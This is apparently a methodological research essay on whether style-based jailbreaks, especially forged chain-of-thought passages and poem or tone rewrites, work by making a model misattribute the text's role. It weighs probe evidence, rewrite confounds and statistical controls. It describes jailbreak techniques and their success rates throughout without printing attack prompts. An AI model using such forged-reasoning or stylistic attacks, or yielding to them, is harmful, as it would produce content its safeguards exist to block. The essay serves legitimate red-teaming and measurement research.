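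The statistical estimate relies on an assumption that Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) call sequential ignorability. The first part of the assumption is that nothing else that affects the variable or the outcome differs systematically between the two styles. Testing every request in both styles mostly meets this condition, except for any unintended changes made in rewriting. The second part is that, among texts of the same style, the variable and the outcome share no unmeasured cause. Rewriting does not ensure this, because the experimenters choose the style of each text but not how much the internal variable responds to it.

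A shared cause is easy to imagine. CoTness climbs as a forged passage goes on, so longer forgeries may average higher readings, and they may also have more room to argue for compliance. In the linear model, such a cause makes e and u, the remaining variation in the variable and in compliance, correlate. Among texts of one style, regressing compliance on the variable gives a slope of

b + Cov(e, u)/Var(e)

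In the original model, e and u are independent, so the last term is zero. If they instead have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and b is zero, the slope is 0.5. An analyst would then report an indirect effect of 0.5a where none exists.

Noise in the probe has the opposite effect. The analyst observes the variable only through the probe's reading, so if half of the reading's variance within a style is noise, the estimated slope is half of b. The estimated indirect effect also halves, and the other half is counted as a direct effect, so pure mediation would look like a mixture of direct and indirect effects.

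More data of the same kind would not show whether the assumption holds. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly e and u would have to correlate for the estimated indirect effect to fall to zero. Ye and colleagues report no such analysis of the destyling results, so the drop from 61% to 10% measures the sum ab + c but not ab and c separately.

### Styles that imitate no other role

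If c is zero, style should affect compliance only by changing which role the model assigns to the text. A user's message rewritten in a frightened tone, for example, still sounds like a user's message. Experiments that change tone or format without imitating a different role therefore give some evidence about whether style affects compliance in other ways, even though they did not use role probes.

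Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, took 512 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and reworded each in eleven styles, including fearful, curious, polite and threatening. They did this once with fixed templates and once by having GPT-4.1 rewrite each prompt. GPT-4.1 also judged the responses of sixteen models. The largest increase in jailbreak success was on Llama-3.2-3B, where the success rate on HarmBench, one of the three collections, rose from 7.0% to 64.5% with the GPT-4.1 rewrites.

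In a further test, GPT-4.1 reworded the styled prompts again, this time into neutral language, before the target model received them. Averaging the published figures over the sixteen models gives:

| Prompts from | Original wording | Rewritten in a style | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 8% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 6% |
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 11% |

The middle column probably overstates the effect of style. Panda and Rai report success rates of at most 14% for each individual style on all three collections. The figures of 29% to 49% are most likely the share of prompts for which at least one of the eleven versions worked, since an average over styles could not exceed the highest rate for a single style. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of eleven would succeed 43% of the time. Part of the increase may therefore come from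 trying eleven wordings instead of one.

Comparing the styles with one another avoids this problem because each style had the same number of attempts. On HarmBench, curious, fearful and compassionate versions succeeded 12% to 14% of the time, while angry, scolding, threatening and passive-aggressive versions succeeded 2% to 5% of the time. On JailbreakHub, success rates hardly differed between styles, ranging from 10% to 13%. Tone seems to matter for some requests, but its effect seems much smaller than the headline increase.

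Panda and Rai treat neutralisation as causal evidence that style itself, not incidental paraphrasing, accounts for much of the attacks' success. The HarmBench figures fit that claim, since neutralising the prompts returns the success rate to about where it started. But on JailbreakHub the rate fell to 6%, when it should have returned to about 32% if neutralising only removed the added style. Panda and Rai say the neutralising step also strips "manipulative framing patterns", and JailbreakHub draws on jailbreaks that people had already used, so GPT-4.1 may well have deleted parts of the original attacks.

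Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, removed format instructions from existing benchmarks, where many harmful prompts ask for a list, a script or an article. They had GPT-4o extract the core request using only words from the original, and discarded the 4% of prompts that this left unchanged. They then gave both versions of the remaining 2,134 prompts to 36 models. The original prompts succeeded more often on 32 of the models (paired test across models, p = 0.0002). The increase was largest in Mistral's models, while Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models showed little increase or even a decrease.

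Asking for a list is partly content under the definition used here, because it changes the request. Extraction can also leave a bare noun phrase with no request, which gives the model less to comply with. In a smaller controlled test, Xiao and colleagues added six format or style instructions to 50 core requests and averaged the change in ASR over the 36 models. Asking for a list raised ASR by 1.5 points, so turning a fragment into a full request cannot account for much in this sample. Asking for a news story raised it by 13.4 points, and asking for Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7.

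Their fine-tuning experiment gives more evidence about how style might come to affect compliance. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions with answers, using a different form of the instructions for each copy, such as requests for lists or poems. They tested every copy on the harmful prompts in several forms. ASR rose most sharply when the harmful prompts had the same form as the harmless training examples, and rose less when the training set also contained instructions without that form. The harmful text was the same for every copy, so the difference came from what the model had learned to associate with a format.

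That association did not depend on exact wording. After training on one phrasing of a list request, the model also became more compliant with harmful list requests that were phrased differently. Sharing the opening words without asking for a list had a much smaller effect.

The training examples and the harmful prompts were all user messages, so the model could learn to comply more readily with user messages in a certain format without mistaking who was speaking. This learned association is a plausible source of c, although the model presumably represents the format internally, so some variable other than the author's role may still mediate the effect. Forged reasoning could benefit from a similar association, because reasoning models learn during training to follow text in that style with an answer. The size of that benefit is unknown. Neither Panda and Rai nor Xiao and colleagues recorded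 whether their rewrites changed Userness or CoTness.

The association is also fairly easy to undo. Xiao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 10,000 harmless poem requests, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) on harmful poem requests by 39 points. Mixing in ordinary examples of refusals reduced the increase to 17 points. When they instead added 50 refusal examples in which the request was phrased as a poem request, the ASR ended 1.5 points below its level before training.

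## What a rewrite changes besides style, and how to control for it

Destyling cut attack success from 61% to 10%, but when a language model paraphrases a passage, it changes more than the style. The new version may be longer or shorter, more fluent, more tentative, or clearer about who is speaking. Any of these changes could affect whether an attack works, and some also change the probe reading.

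### What the rewriter alters

Ye and colleagues asked the model that wrote each forgery to rewrite it in the same conversation. They asked for a single paragraph with the same content in ordinary language, with less repetition and fewer unusual terms. Some of these changes affect more than style. Cutting repetition makes a passage less emphatic, and removing an unusual term may remove part of the invented policy that the passage cites.

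The instruction barely limits length, which may affect both the average CoTness of a forgery and how much it argues for complying.

Fluency and explicitness tend to change together. Forged reasoning imitates a telegraphic style full of sentence fragments, and turning these into full sentences adds connecting words. That could make the argument more persuasive, or make it more obvious that the passage is meant to obtain something forbidden. Confidence can also change, as when a clipped statement that a policy allows something becomes a milder claim that the policy would seem to allow it. The milder claim might make a model comply less often, regardless of how the model represents the author.

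A rewrite can also change the implied speaker, for example by turning a passage about "the user" into the user's own plea. The role confusion hypothesis is about this change in speaker, so controlling for it would remove part of the effect under study.

A rewrite may also make the text more or less usual for the target model, and very small differences can matter. In the chat format of gpt-oss-20b, reasoning begins immediately after a special token, so its first word has no space before it. "The" without a leading space is a different token from "The" with one, and Ye and colleagues found that only the version without the space strongly raises CoTness. A rewrite that opens with another word removes this cue, although few readers would call that a change of style.

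Charles Ye conceded to Mogford that destyling "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously". This concern applies to the forged-reasoning experiments. Writing as charlescye, he says the experiments that keep the command fixed and vary only its frame are cleaner. How much a side effect matters depends on the claim. If destyling works by making the text more tentative, the way a text is written still affects attack success, but it would be wrong to say that the rewrite worked by changing whose text the model took it to be.

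### Evidence from prefilled text

A commenter on Mogford's post reports that destyling introduced "a bunch of confounds in our prefill paper". The commenter does not name the paper, but the remark fits what *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports about rewriting. That paper tests whether models notice a prefill, which is text that someone inserts into the model's own turn as if the model had written it.

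They began with 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as tea or coffee, and for each model kept only those it answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's preference. The model under test wrote each text, and four other models rephrased it in their own voices while keeping the argument, so stance and voice varied independently.

The experimenters recorded two outcomes. Detection means the model, when asked afterwards, said some of the text was not its own. Resistance means its final answer departed from the stance of the inserted text. The table gives odds ratios for the four models that detected prefills more often than chance. A ratio above 1 means the change made the outcome more likely.

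| Model | Foreign voice, detection | Opposing stance, detection | Foreign voice, resistance | Opposing stance, resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, a foreign voice greatly raised the odds of detection but had a small and inconsistent effect on resistance. For Opus 4.5, a second analysis that allowed for differences between questions put the effect on resistance close to zero. Stance had a far larger effect on resistance than on detection, partly because of how resistance is measured. A model can resist a text that agrees with it only by abandoning a preference it has already stated seven times.

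In these models, style changed the models' answers about authorship but had little effect on their behaviour. That is some evidence against behaviour always following perceived authorship, but the comparison with jailbreaks is loose because choosing a drink is unlike answering a harmful request. A yes-or-no answer given afterwards also may not match what the model represented while processing the text. In Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, a foreign voice left detection unchanged but lowered the odds of resistance by nearly 40%, which is consistent with wording affecting behaviour by a route other than perceived authorship.

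The experiment also shows how hard it is to isolate voice. The own-voice text came straight from the target model, while the foreign-voice text had passed through a rewriter, so part of the voice effect could come from rewriting itself. Even the own-voice text was not quite in the model's natural style, because the model wrote it on request. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 five of its ordinary answers to imitate, its detection of opposing text fell from 34% to 6% when the text was inserted as reasoning, and from 35% to zero when it was inserted as the opening of an answer.

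Evaluation software can also add cues. In a separate test on agent transcripts, the software had put hidden tags into some messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often it denied writing messages.

Exaggerating the style can reveal an effect that a subtler rewrite misses, but it does not make the test cleaner. Wang and colleagues also rewrote the inserted text as pirate speech, in capitals and in cute internet slang. Gemma 3 27B detected 1.0% of the texts in capitals and 95.7% of those in slang, so some models that seemed insensitive to voice had needed a bigger difference. But the researchers warn that such rewrites may draw a model into role-play. The rewrites can also change which trials count. After the researchers excluded refusals triggered by safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 had 1,978 valid trials in slang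 and 3,468 in capitals. In a jailbreak experiment, a similar exclusion would discard part of the outcome.

### Placebo rewrites

The simplest control is a placebo rewrite, in which the same rewriter rewords the text to a similar extent but keeps its style. If attack success still falls, the rewording caused that drop, and the experimenter can subtract it from the apparent effect of removing the style.

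The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Suppose a model writes 100 arguments for compliance in a reasoning style and 100 matching arguments in a plain style. A rewriter then produces a placebo version and a destyled version of each reasoning-style argument. Attack success is:

| Invented example | As first written | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning style | 60% | 44% (placebo) |
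| Plain style | 28% | 12% (destyled) |

Comparing only the original forgeries with the destyled ones would give a style effect of 48 percentage points. The placebo shows that rewriting alone accounts for 16 of those points, which leaves 32 for style. The difference between styles before any rewriting, shown in the left-hand column, is also 32 points.

Rewriting may affect the two styles differently. If plain arguments succeeded 14% of the time as first written, rewriting would lower success by 16 points in the reasoning style but only 2 in the plain style. The style effect would then be 46 points before rewriting and 32 after it, and neither would be the single correct figure. This could easily happen when success rates are near zero, because they have little room to fall. With 100 independent attacks per cell, sampling error would also give the 16-point placebo effect a 95% interval of about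 2 to 30 points.

Running the probe on the placebo rewrite can also help with the causal question. If CoTness were to stay at 79% while success fell by 16 points, rewording would have affected behaviour in a way the probe does not detect.

Ye and colleagues did not run a placebo, but one of their partial rewrites comes close. It changed only the pronouns, using the same rewriter and the same instruction to preserve the argument, and hardly affected CoTness or success. Passing text through this rewriter therefore seems to do little harm by itself. However, a pronoun edit leaves most of the wording unchanged, and a full rewording might do more damage.

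A placebo does not control for side effects that occur only when the rewriter removes the style. If destyling makes the text more tentative and the placebo does not, comparing the two still mixes the effect of style with the effect of confidence. The experimenter must also confirm that the placebo kept the style, preferably without using the role probe, because discarding placebo texts with low CoTness would select texts by the quantity being tested.

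### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem with reward models, which score the answers of language models and are often used to train them. It measures how much an attribute such as length or sentiment changes the score. Comparing an answer with a rewritten version does not isolate the attribute, because the rewriter also corrects spelling and tidies the prose. The method therefore rewrites the rewritten version to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites.

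Here is the method applied to style. Let Re(y, 0) be text y rewritten without the style, Re(y, 1) the text rewritten with it, and R the outcome. For texts that originally had the style, the estimated effect is the average of

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For texts that were originally plain, it is the average of

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The overall estimate weights the two averages by the number of texts in each group. The averages may differ, because adding a reasoning style to a plain argument may not have as large an effect as removing it from a forgery. The destyling experiment tests only removal.

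The method gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the outcome independently of the style. For a text with style s and incidental features k, such as spelling, the outcome can then take the form f(s) + g(k), leaving out whatever rewriting never changes. Comparing a styled original with a single rewrite gives

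f(1) − f(0) + g(k in the original) − g(k after rewriting)

and the last two terms are the bias. When the experimenter compares two rewritten versions, both contain incidental features that the rewriter introduced. These have the same average effect in either direction, so they cancel.

Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added misspellings only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6 as written, −5.6 after a rewrite changed its opening, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points, but the difference arose because the rewriter also fixed the spelling. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite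 estimate became steadily worse as more misspellings were added, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

For real reward models too, simply comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger estimated effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues therefore suggest that the reported bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact.

Double rewriting doesn't undo side effects, but it balances them across the two versions being compared. For example, to make a review start with a vowel, the rewriter changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". Both versions therefore contained the same factual error.

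This method would be inexpensive to try on forged reasoning, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. Its assumptions are a greater obstacle. Removing a reasoning style may make text more tentative and restoring it may make the text firmer, in which case comparing the two rewrites would not cancel out the change in confidence. Side effects are also unlikely to add independently to the success rate, because it cannot fall below zero. For example, clumsy wording might spoil a forgery that works half the time but make no difference to one that almost always fails. The estimate will also be too low if the second rewrite imitates reasoning less well than the original forgery did.

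Even a perfect double rewrite, like any other rewriting experiment, would measure only the total effect of style, ab + c.

### Crossing style with content

A 2×2 design pairs each style with each kind of content, so it can show whether the effect of style depends on what the text argues. In the prefill experiment, the content was a stance for or against the model's preference. For forged reasoning, an experimenter could vary the conclusion, so that half the passages conclude that the model should answer a request and half that it should refuse. Each conclusion would be written in both a reasoning style and plain prose.

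This test should use harmless requests. Models already refuse nearly all harmful ones, so a passage that argues for refusal could hardly raise the refusal rate. If the reasoning style just makes models more compliant, they should answer more often, whatever the passage concludes. If models act on reasoning-style text because they treat it as their own reasoning, the style should produce more answers when the passage argues for answering and more refusals when it argues for refusing.

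The second result would rule out a general increase in compliance but would not establish role confusion, because a model could learn to follow conclusions written in that style without representing them as its own. The design also does not remove the side effects of rewriting, so the texts in every cell still need to be rewritten the same number of times.

### Changing one feature at a time

Single-feature edits, such as the partial rewrites by Ye and colleagues, separate the effects of features that a full rewrite changes together. The separate effects of their syntax, five-phrase and pronoun edits add up to 60 points of CoTness and 57 points of attack success, compared with 59 and 51 for full destyling. These three features could therefore account for nearly the whole effect, leaving little to attribute to other side effects.

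That reading assumes the edits do not overlap, but they probably do. Completing a fragment changes its length and fluency as well as its syntax. Replacing "the user" removes both a frequent phrase and a sign of who is speaking. A single-feature edit changes fewer things than a full rewrite, but it still changes more than one, and a language model still makes the edit.

### Checking the content and changing the rewriter

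Ye and colleagues told the rewriter to keep the content but do not describe checking whether it did. Wang and colleagues checked by giving another model the question and the inserted text, without saying which option the text was meant to favour, and dropped texts whose leaning the model could not identify. They repeated this check after rephrasing, and the pass rate changed by only 0.2% on average. They also told the rephrasers to keep most texts within 20% of the original length, and did not show them the question.

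This check catches a rewrite that reverses or blurs the position, but it would miss one that takes the same position less firmly or drops a supporting detail. For forged reasoning, raters should therefore also judge whether both versions cite the same policy, reach the same conclusion and express equal certainty. Raters can't be fully blind, because the style reveals which version they are reading. To reduce this problem, some raters could list the claims in each passage, and others could compare the lists without seeing the passages.

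Using several rewriters guards against the habits of any one of them. The prefill study used four, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues report similar attack success when a different model writes the forgeries. This supports the 61% figure but not the 10% figure, which depends on the rewriter. Using several rewriters cannot reveal a habit they all share, and language models trained to write polished prose may well all correct grammar or soften strong claims.

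### Style in the answer and the judge

Style could also bias how the judge scores the model's answers. A model that has read forged reasoning may answer in a similar style, perhaps more tersely or with more references to policy. If the judge is more likely to label such an answer harmful, measured attack success will differ between styles even when the answers are equally harmful.

In the chat experiments of Ye and colleagues, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not see the forged reasoning, so the attack's style could affect its verdict only through the answer. The same model had also written and destyled the forgeries. The identical verdicts from other judges came from the agent experiment, where the question was more clear-cut than whether an answer is harmful. Those runs also included no destyled forgeries, so agreement between judges was not tested for the comparison between 61% and 10%.

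Judge bias is still unlikely to explain that whole gap. If the true success rate were the same for both styles, the judge's error rates in the two conditions would have to add up to at least 51 points, so it would have to misjudge at least a quarter of all answers on average. The errors would also have to favour opposite verdicts in the two conditions, unless the judge made nearly all of them in one condition.

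Mogford labelled a balanced sample of 20 cases from his replication by hand and agreed with his own LLM judge on all 20. If the true disagreement rate were 25%, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time. The result is still compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 14%, or about 26% for each verdict if "balanced" means ten cases of each. Mogford used a different judge from the original paper, so his check is only indirect evidence about the original figures.

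A modest judge bias could create or hide smaller effects, such as the 3-point difference between plausible and absurd forgeries or the 3-point effect of changing the pronouns. To detect such a bias, researchers would need to have human raters label separate samples of answers to styled and destyled attacks, without knowing which attack produced each answer, and then compare the judge's error rates in the two samples. Agreement between judges, even when high, is weaker evidence against bias, because two judges that respond to style in the same way would also agree. In the prefill study, for example, two models agreed closely on whether an answer resisted the inserted stance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, but they could still share a bias.

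## Correlation between probe reading and jailbreak success, pooled and with style held fixed

Destyling lowers both average CoTness and average attack success, but these averages cannot show whether the texts with high readings are the ones that succeed. To find out, experimenters have to pair each text's reading with the outcome of the same attempt. They can then compute the correlation across all texts or within each style, and the results can be very different.

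### The pooled result

Ye and colleagues tried each of 313 requests twice on gpt-oss-20b, once with the original forged reasoning and once with the destyled version, for a total of 626 attempts. They measured the CoTness of the forged text, divided the attempts into equal-sized quantiles by that reading, and computed the ASR in each. The ASR rose with each quantile, from 9% in the lowest to 90% in the highest.

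They call this pattern a dose-response. In the April 2026 version of the paper, they write that it "confirms the causal pathway" from sounding like a role, through internal confusion, to a safety failure. In the ICML version, they write that it "supports the pathway", but an appendix still uses the verb "confirm".

The weaker verb is more accurate, because the 626 attempts mix two groups that differ in both quantities. The original forgeries average 79% CoTness and the destyled ones 29%, so the top quantile probably consists mostly of originals and the bottom one mostly of destyled texts. Suppose the reading had no bearing on success among texts of the same style. The success rate in a quantile would then be

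ASR = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀

where q is the share of original forgeries in that quantile, p₁ is their overall success rate and p₀ is the rate for destyled texts. With p₁ at 85% and p₀ at 10%, success would climb from 10% where q is zero, through 48% where the styles are evenly mixed, to 85% where every text is an original. The curve would rise smoothly as long as q rose with CoTness.

How much of the published curve this explains depends on which of the paper's two success rates for the original forgeries on gpt-oss-20b is right, more than 80% or 61%. Suppose the quantiles are fifths, with about 125 attempts each, and the top fifth contains only original forgeries. At 90% success, about 113 of those attempts succeed. If the original forgeries succeed 85% of the time overall, the 188 outside the top fifth must succeed about 82% of the time, so success rises only slightly with CoTness within the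 style. If they succeed 61% of the time overall, those 188 succeed only about 42% of the time, and CoTness strongly predicts success within the style. The 61% figure is probably an average over six models, which makes the weaker relationship more likely.

### A correlation with no gap inside either style

An invented example shows how misleading a pooled comparison can be. An experimenter tests 100 texts in a reasoning style and 100 in plain prose. Of the styled texts, 80 have a high probe reading, and styled texts succeed as jailbreaks 60% of the time whether their reading is high or low. Of the plain texts, 10 have a high reading, and plain texts succeed 10% of the time at either reading.

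| Invented example | High reading | Low reading |
|---|---|---|
| Styled texts | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) | 12 of 20 succeed (60%) |
| Plain texts | 1 of 10 succeeds (10%) | 9 of 90 succeed (10%) |
| All texts | 49 of 90 succeed (54%) | 21 of 110 succeed (19%) |

In the pooled data, texts with a high reading succeed almost three times as often as those with a low reading, a gap of 35 percentage points. Among texts of the same style, the reading does not predict success. The pooled gap arises because 89% of the high-reading texts are styled, compared with 18% of the low-reading ones, and styled texts have a success rate 50 points higher than unstyled texts. Multiplying the 71-point difference in the share of styled texts by this 50-point difference in success gives the whole gap.

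Kumar's deception probes had a similar weakness. They detected the prompt to lie but did not separate the false answers given under that prompt from the true ones.

### Ways to hold style fixed

The simplest way to hold style fixed is stratification. The analyst compares jailbreak success rates at high and low probe readings within each style, then averages the differences, usually giving more weight to larger groups. In the invented example, both differences are zero, so their average is too.

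Regression does the same job without cutting the reading into "high" and "low". For a probability of success P, a reading M and a style indicator S (1 for styled, 0 for plain), the analyst fits

log [P / (1 − P)] = α + βM + γS

The coefficient β describes how the log-odds of success change with the reading among texts of one style. Adding an M × S term would let that slope differ between styles. Ye and colleagues fit a regression of this kind to their agent experiment, with the injected text's declared role in place of style, but report none for the 626 forged-reasoning attempts.

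This regression estimates the slope imprecisely when style and reading are closely related. In a linear model, the variance of the estimated slope grows by a factor of 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in the reading that style explains. If the average readings for the two styles are 50 points apart and the standard deviation within each style is 10 points, R² is 0.86 and the variance is about seven times what it would be if style and reading were unrelated.

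Matched pairs can also control for differences between requests. The 626 attempts already form pairs, but the two texts in each pair answer the same request in different styles. Holding style fixed requires two forgeries for the same request, both in a reasoning style but with different probe readings. If the reading were irrelevant, then among pairs in which only one forgery succeeds, the successful one should have the higher reading about half the time. For example, if only one forgery succeeded in 30 of 100 pairs, and it had the higher reading in 20 of those 30, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Ye and colleagues made only one original forgery per request, so this test would need new ones.

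Pairs of this kind remove a bias that the other two methods do not. Some requests may be so alarming that the model refuses them under nearly any wording, and the model that writes the forgeries may also imitate reasoning less fluently on those topics. The probe reading would then predict jailbreak success within a style because both depend on the request.

An analyst can also compute the AUROC separately for each style. In the invented example, with ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.69, but within each style it is 0.5, no better than guessing. The pooled value is higher because 5,800 of the 9,100 pairs of a success and a failure contain texts of different styles, and in most of those the successful text is the styled one.

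Conditional probing measures how much the reading improves a prediction that already uses style. The analyst trains one classifier on the style label alone and another on the label plus the reading, then compares their predictions on held-out attempts. Their performance can be measured by the uncertainty that remains about each outcome, where 1 bit corresponds to a coin toss and 0 to certainty. In the invented example, the uncertainty starts at 0.93 bits. Knowing the reading alone lowers it to 0.83, knowing the style alone lowers it to 0.72, and knowing both also lowers it to 0.72.

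The same method works with the whole activation vector in place of the probe reading. It then tests whether the model's internal state contains any information about jailbreak success beyond style. Any improvement in prediction would not be specific to roles. Classifiers trained to predict jailbreak success also often fail to transfer from one family of attacks to another.

In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues compared a role reading with simpler predictors. They used 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the user. The ratio of Systemness (the system-role reading) to Userness had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens, 0.60 for the average size of the activations and 0.52 for a control with shuffled labels. The ratio clearly predicted better than each alternative on its own. A conditional test would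 measure how much it adds to token count and activation size, which matters because Systemness depends heavily on a token's position.

### Mogford's within-style comparison

Mogford reports that in his replication the probe's ability to predict jailbreak success "collapses once style is held fixed". He treats this as one of two clues that whatever the probe measures does not cause jailbreaks to succeed, but says they do not settle the question. The text of his post gives no correlation, AUC or sample size, so readers cannot tell whether the relationship was close to zero or the estimate was too imprecise to detect one.

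Which of the two applies could easily depend on the sample size. His steering experiment used 16 harmful questions, each with a styled forgery and a destyled control. Before steering, 75% of the styled forgeries and 25% of the destyled controls succeeded. If the within-style comparison used the same texts, it had 12 successes and 4 failures among the styled forgeries, and 4 successes and 12 failures among the destyled controls. With so few cases, an uninformative probe would produce AUCs between about 0.16 and 0.84 in 95% of samples, so only a very strong relationship would stand out. He also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so each text yields a single success or failure and no estimate of how close it came to the other outcome.

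The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. Mogford reports style results of about 87% at layer 8 but only about 67% at layer 12, which he says the original paper used. A probe that measures the internal variable less accurately at one layer would also predict success less well there.

He calls his two clues "unconfounded", which is too strong for this clue even if the collapse is real. Fixing the style removes style as a confounder, but it also removes most of the variation in the reading, and either change could weaken the prediction.

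### Poems and prose

A larger study of a different kind of jailbreak, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for prediction within a style. The researchers took 1,197 harmful prose prompts from a safety benchmark and had a language model turn the benchmark's requests into 1,200 poems. They gave all 2,397 prompts to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. The prose prompts succeeded 10.4% of the time and the poems 46.9%.

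While the model generated the first 50 tokens of its answer, the experimenters recorded its attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. They condensed these weights into 72 numbers for each prompt. Each number is the average attention to one of six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful content or punctuation, in one group of layers during one stage of the answer.

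A linear classifier trained on these numbers distinguished poems from prose with an AUC of 0.997. Separate classifiers trained to predict jailbreak success within each format reached only 0.709 for prose and 0.722 for poems. Two kinds of nonlinear classifier did no better, so the lower scores do not seem to result from using a linear one. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model detects the poetic format but that its attention patterns do not reliably indicate whether it will answer safely.

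Within the poems, the attention features separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.72, which is well short of reliable but still above chance. Format alone predicts success about as well across the whole dataset. In the published counts, poems make up 563 of the 688 successes and 637 of the 1,709 failures, which gives an AUC of about 0.72. The prose figure is less certain, since only 125 prose prompts succeeded and the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the test folds.

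The near-perfect score for format is also less remarkable than it looks. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. Longer prompts spread attention over more tokens, so average attention per token probably indicates length, and therefore format. The features also record attention to figurative language, which is far more common in poems.

Sorokoletova and colleagues trained new classifiers directly on success, which gives the features the best chance of predicting it. The equivalent of Mogford's test would instead take the format classifier's score and check whether the most poem-like poems succeed most often. They also took the features while the model was writing its answer, whereas a role probe can take its reading from the prompt alone. Their result shows that a model's internal state can reveal a text's style almost perfectly and still predict the outcome only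 moderately well within that style, but it cannot show that role readings behave the same way.

The same researchers also edited individual poetic features in 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts. Adding rhyme to refused prose prompts made 7 of 30 succeed. They attribute these successes to vocabulary, because finding a rhyme had meant replacing explicit harmful words with milder synonyms. How plainly a poem names the harm may therefore be one source of the variation within a format, and may affect success more than how poetic the poem is.

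### Whether CoTness varies enough within a style

Charles Ye, replying to Mogford as charlescye, offers another explanation for the within-style result. He writes that the forged-reasoning experiment is messy, so CoTness has to vary a lot before its correlation with jailbreak success appears. He thinks it varies too little within a single style.

This effect is well known in statistics as range restriction, and a standard formula predicts its size. Let r be the correlation over the full range and u the spread of the reading within one style, as a fraction of its full spread (both measured as standard deviations). If the relationship is linear and style affects success only through the reading, as mediation with an accurate probe would imply, the correlation within a style is

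r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r at 0.6 and u at 0.3, the numerator is 0.18, the denominator is 0.82, and the within-style correlation is about 0.22. An experimenter would need roughly 160 texts of a single style for an 80% chance of detecting this correlation at the usual 5% significance level. With 16 texts, the chance is about 13%.

The starting value of 0.6 is a guess, since Ye and colleagues report success by quantile and give no correlation. It is a reasonable guess because the style label alone has a correlation of 0.53 with success if original and destyled forgeries succeed 61% and 10% of the time, and 0.75 if the rates are 85% and 10%.

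So range restriction could explain a null result in a sample as small as Mogford's. It would be a much weaker explanation for a null result in the original data, which contain 313 forgeries in each style. If the true correlation were 0.22, a test on 313 forgeries would detect it about 98% of the time. Ye and colleagues already have a reading and an outcome for each text, so they could run this test without running new attacks.

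The spread of CoTness within a style may also be more than 30% of the full spread. With two equal groups 50 points apart, 30% implies a standard deviation of only about 8 points within each style. Ye and colleagues give the average for each style but not the spread. However, the attack they choose as representative scores 64% in its original form and 12% after destyling, which is 15 and 17 points below the respective averages. If the standard deviation were 8 points, both versions would be about two standard deviations below average, which would make the attack an odd choice. If the typical deviation is closer to 15 points, the spread within a style is about half the full spread, the expected correlation is about 0.35, and about 60 texts would be enough.

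The slope is a better test of mediation than the correlation. Restricting the range of the reading weakens its correlation with success but does not change how much success rises per point of CoTness, provided the relationship is linear and the reading is accurate. If the original forgeries succeed 85% of the time and the destyled ones 10%, success rises by about 1.5 percentage points for each point of CoTness between the two averages. Under mediation, a similar slope should appear within each style, although it may flatten near 0% and 100%. With 313 original forgeries and a standard deviation of 8 points in CoTness, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.25, small enough to distinguish a slope of 1.5 from zero. With 16 texts, the standard error would be about 1.1, which is too large to do so.

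### Noise in the probe

These calculations assume that the probe measures the internal variable without error. A real probe adds noise, and holding style fixed makes that noise matter more, because it reduces the variation in the variable without reducing the noise.

Suppose the variable itself has a correlation of 0.6 with success over the full range, and noise accounts for 10% of the pooled variance in the reading. The noise lowers the pooled correlation only from 0.60 to 0.57. If the variable's spread within a style is 30% of its full spread, its variance there is only 9% as large, and the same noise makes up more than half of the variance in the reading. It lowers the within-style correlation from 0.22 to 0.15.

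| Spread of the variable within a style | Correlation without noise | Texts needed | Correlation with noise | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of full spread | 0.60 | 20 | 0.57 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 60 | 0.29 | 90 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 160 | 0.15 | 360 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 350 | 0.08 | 1,350 |

The required numbers are approximate and again assume an 80% chance of detection. In the third row, with noise, 313 texts of one style would be slightly too few. A regression with a style term would use all 626 attempts across both styles, which would be enough.

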